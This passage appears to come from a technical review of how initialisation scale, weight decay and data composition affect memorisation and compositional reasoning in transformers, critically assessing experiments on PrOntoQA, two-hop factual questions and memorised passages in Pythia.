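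The other experiment varied the initialisation of a convolutional image generator rather than a transformer. The generator drew an object from a code for its colour, shape and size. Its training images showed small red, small blue and large red triangles, but the only circles were large and blue, so it could fit the data without linking one part of the code to shape alone. Given the code for a small red circle, it drew a triangle at the default γ = 0.5 but a circle when the initial weights were small enough.

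### Why more data can speed up training

Each PrOntoQA problem sets out a hierarchy of categories, and the network has to judge whether a chain of several inferences is correct. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training problems and recorded how many training steps the networks needed to fit them.

With large initial weights and weak weight decay, adding training problems at first slowed fitting, and accuracy on new problems stayed poor. Beyond a certain number of problems, adding more made fitting faster, and accuracy on new problems rose. With small initial weights and strong weight decay, the networks fitted the same amount of data faster and generalised better.

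Zhang and colleagues attribute the slow part to memorisation, since more answers take longer to store. They suggest that the network eventually can't memorise all the data and must fit them by reasoning instead. But the network probably did not run out of space. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so at about 2 bits per parameter it could store about 250 million yes-or-no answers. The network also learned to predict the text of the problems, but even at 100 bits per problem it could store about 2.5 million of them.

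Another explanation comes from the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, in which, above a critical amount of data, a network needs smaller weights to implement the rule than to store a table, even if it still has room for the table. Fitting can then speed up because every extra problem trains the same few operations.

The test problems were new, but they required only kinds of inference that had appeared in training. The test can therefore distinguish storing examples from learning something general, but it can't rule out a solution like the pair-level one in the anchor task.

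### Reasoning or predictable text?

Yao and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on 5,000 sequences from PrOntoQA and 5,000 from TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories in simple words, for 200 epochs at γ = 0.8. Here the PrOntoQA examples included the written steps of each argument.

The training loss fell much faster on PrOntoQA than on TinyStories. Early in training, the average cosine similarity between token embeddings was 0.123 for PrOntoQA and 0.531 for TinyStories, so the tokens of the logic problems were easier to tell apart. Yao and colleagues see both results as signs of a preference for reasoning.

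A simpler explanation for the difference in loss is that PrOntoQA is more repetitive than stories. It builds its sentences from a few templates, such as "Every A is a B", so a network can predict many of the words without following the argument. In a story, far more words could plausibly come next. Even a network that only memorised phrases would reduce its loss faster on PrOntoQA.

Templates could also explain the embeddings. In next-token prediction, how a token's embedding moves early in training depends on its label distribution, meaning which tokens follow it and how often. In templated text, each word has only a few typical successors. For example, "every" comes before a category, and "is" often comes before "a". In stories, common words such as "and" follow many different words, which makes the label distributions more alike. The measurements fit the theory that label distributions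 shape the embeddings, but these distributions can differ even in text that requires no reasoning.

Yao and colleagues give only one initialisation for this experiment, γ = 0.8, so the experiment also can't show that small initial weights caused the difference. A better test would measure the loss only on words that depend on the argument, and repeat the training with larger initial weights. A control dataset could keep the templates but scramble the conclusions.

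### Does lower perplexity mean more composing?

Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million parameters, on 40 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a large collection of text and code. Some runs used only code from GitHub, and others added Wikipedia. In both cases, smaller initial weights led to lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

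When trained on GitHub alone, the model with small initial weights pulled ahead after about 2 billion tokens, or 5% of the run. With Wikipedia added, it took about 30 billion tokens, or 75% of the run. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues present this as further evidence that small initial weights favour reasoning. They also suggest using small weights for tasks such as code generation and larger ones for memorising text.

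Lower perplexity alone doesn't show that a model composes more, because perplexity averages over all tokens and also falls when the model gets better at grammar, copying variable names or recalling facts. Code is more repetitive than encyclopedia articles, so the earlier advantage on GitHub could be due to more predictable text.

The final results also show no sign of a trade-off between composition and memory. The model with small initial weights ended up better on data that include Wikipedia, where seriously weakened memory might have made it worse. However, the combined figure could hide a loss on Wikipedia itself. Zhang and colleagues still expect that a stronger preference for reasoning could weaken recall, and they propose letting such models look facts up in an external store.

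For their larger model, Hang and colleagues chose γ = 0.58, which is much milder than the 0.8 used in the anchor experiments and close to the exponent of an ordinary small GPT-2.

### Two-hop questions about real places and people

The experiments on stored facts suggested that networks need many two-hop questions per fact, and natural data rarely contain that many. Suppose that V entities have b facts each on average. There are Vb single facts and, if the links are random, about Vb² two-hop chains, or b chains per fact. Wang, Yue and colleagues used synthetic data with 20 facts per entity, which allowed up to about 20 two-hop questions per fact.

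Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, worked with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia that has only about one inferred fact for every two single facts. They used a language model to write more of both:

| Type of question | Original single facts | Original inferred facts | Single facts after | Inferred facts after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
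| Comparison | 120 | 60 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 |
| Composition | 200 | 100 | 800 | 5,000 | 6.25 |

A comparison question asks, for example, whether two landmarks are in the same country. A composition question chains facts, such as a person's spouse and the spouse's nationality. Abramov and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps, with a decay coefficient of 1, and reported the best of three runs. With the facts written as short triplets, the results were:

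| Network and test | Comparison | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Without added data, OOD | 59% | 3% |
| With added data, ID | 100% | 93% |
| With added data, OOD | 96% | 7% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 95% to 100% therefore applies only to comparison. For composition, accuracy on the out-of-distribution test did not jump late in training, although the ratio was well above the 3.6 that Abramov and colleagues took as the minimum for slow generalisation.

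Wang, Yue and colleagues found the same contrast with invented facts and traced it to the extra copy of the second fact that only composition requires. Abramov and colleagues suggest that composition may need larger or better targeted additions. If the missing copy is the cause, a higher ratio will help only when the new questions use the relevant facts as the second hop.

This reading depends on how the OOD questions differed from the training questions. The paper defines OOD questions as those built from facts that appear in no training question, but its description of the experiments mentions only new combinations. The gap between 93% and 7% fits the stricter definition better.

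The comparison task was also quite simple. The original facts covered places in five countries, so if the added places stayed within those countries, the upper layers had to compare only 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values. When the facts appeared in full Wikipedia-style paragraphs instead of triplets, the network learned more slowly and improved only modestly on the OOD test.

Abramov and colleagues also argue that adding facts can help even when the facts are false, because the network is forced to rely on the relations between facts. This may be true for learning to combine facts, but the paper leaves the effect on the network's factual accuracy to future work.

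### Memorised passages in language models

Language models sometimes reproduce whole passages from their training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied how this develops in Pythia, a family of openly documented models, at sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Their sample contained 32 memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, 32 that appeared at most five times, and matching control groups.

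In the model with one billion parameters, the loss on frequent passages separated from the loss on the controls after 256 steps, and the loss on rare passages did so after 1,000. Both happened within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model could predict more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost twice the share for the controls. Its score on a test that pairs grammatical sentences with slightly altered ungrammatical ones reached its first plateau at about the same time.

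Memorisation and basic grammar therefore developed together, unlike in grokking. But learning grammar is a different kind of generalisation from combining facts, so the result doesn't show when Pythia learned to compose.

Eichin and colleagues studied what preserves or erases a memorised passage by splitting simulated training updates into the contributions of the passage itself, the other data and weight decay. They then checked whether each contribution would raise or lower the loss on the passage. Other data and weight decay both tended to erase the frequent passages, especially in the lower layers, so these passages had to be repeated to stay memorised. Both had much less effect on rare memorised passages.

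Weight decay had a weaker effect in larger models, and in the largest it slightly favoured memorised passages on average. In the small networks of Doshi and colleagues, by contrast, strong decay removed memorised labels. Eichin and colleagues estimated the immediate effect of decay at saved Pythia checkpoints rather than retraining the models with other decay coefficients, and they had to omit one part of each update because optimiser records were missing. Their method can't show how much the final models would memorise with stronger decay.

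The feed-forward layers contributed most to learning the passages, but the parameters whose removal erased the passages were mostly in attention layers. In models of up to one billion parameters, altering a single attention head was enough to erase them. As in Yang's experiments on modular addition, storage was not confined to the feed-forward layers.

### Two-hop reasoning without written steps

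Pretrained language models can sometimes chain facts in a single pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason in multiple steps, describes a process similar to the one in small networks, with the bridge entity appearing in earlier layers than the answer.

Many errors occur because the model finds the bridge entity too late. Copying a vector from a later layer to an earlier one and rerunning the layers in between can correct some of these errors. This fits the idea that the second lookup needs enough layers after the first. Llama 2 models often recalled the bridge entity but failed to use it in the second hop.

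Correct answers can also come from shortcuts, such as a direct association between the first item and the answer. In one study that Pan and colleagues review, accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three when the experimenters removed such shortcuts. Their survey dates from January 2026, so this figure describes earlier models, not the strongest models of late 2026.

Models in another study took a similar shortcut in arithmetic. They treated operations as if their order didn't matter, and their accuracy collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises. Anchor tasks based on addition can't detect this error.

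In their survey, Pan and colleagues conclude that reasoning without written steps emerges through grokking. This conclusion is too broad, since much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on synthetic facts, and even these networks can combine exposed facts without a long delay if they see enough two-hop questions. The survey also cites evidence that, in large-scale pretraining, different domains move from memorising to generalising at different times. A loss averaged over all the training data could hide these shifts within domains.

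An analysis of 20 benchmarks, also cited in the survey, found that writing out the steps gave large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic. On other tasks, it helped much less or made results worse.
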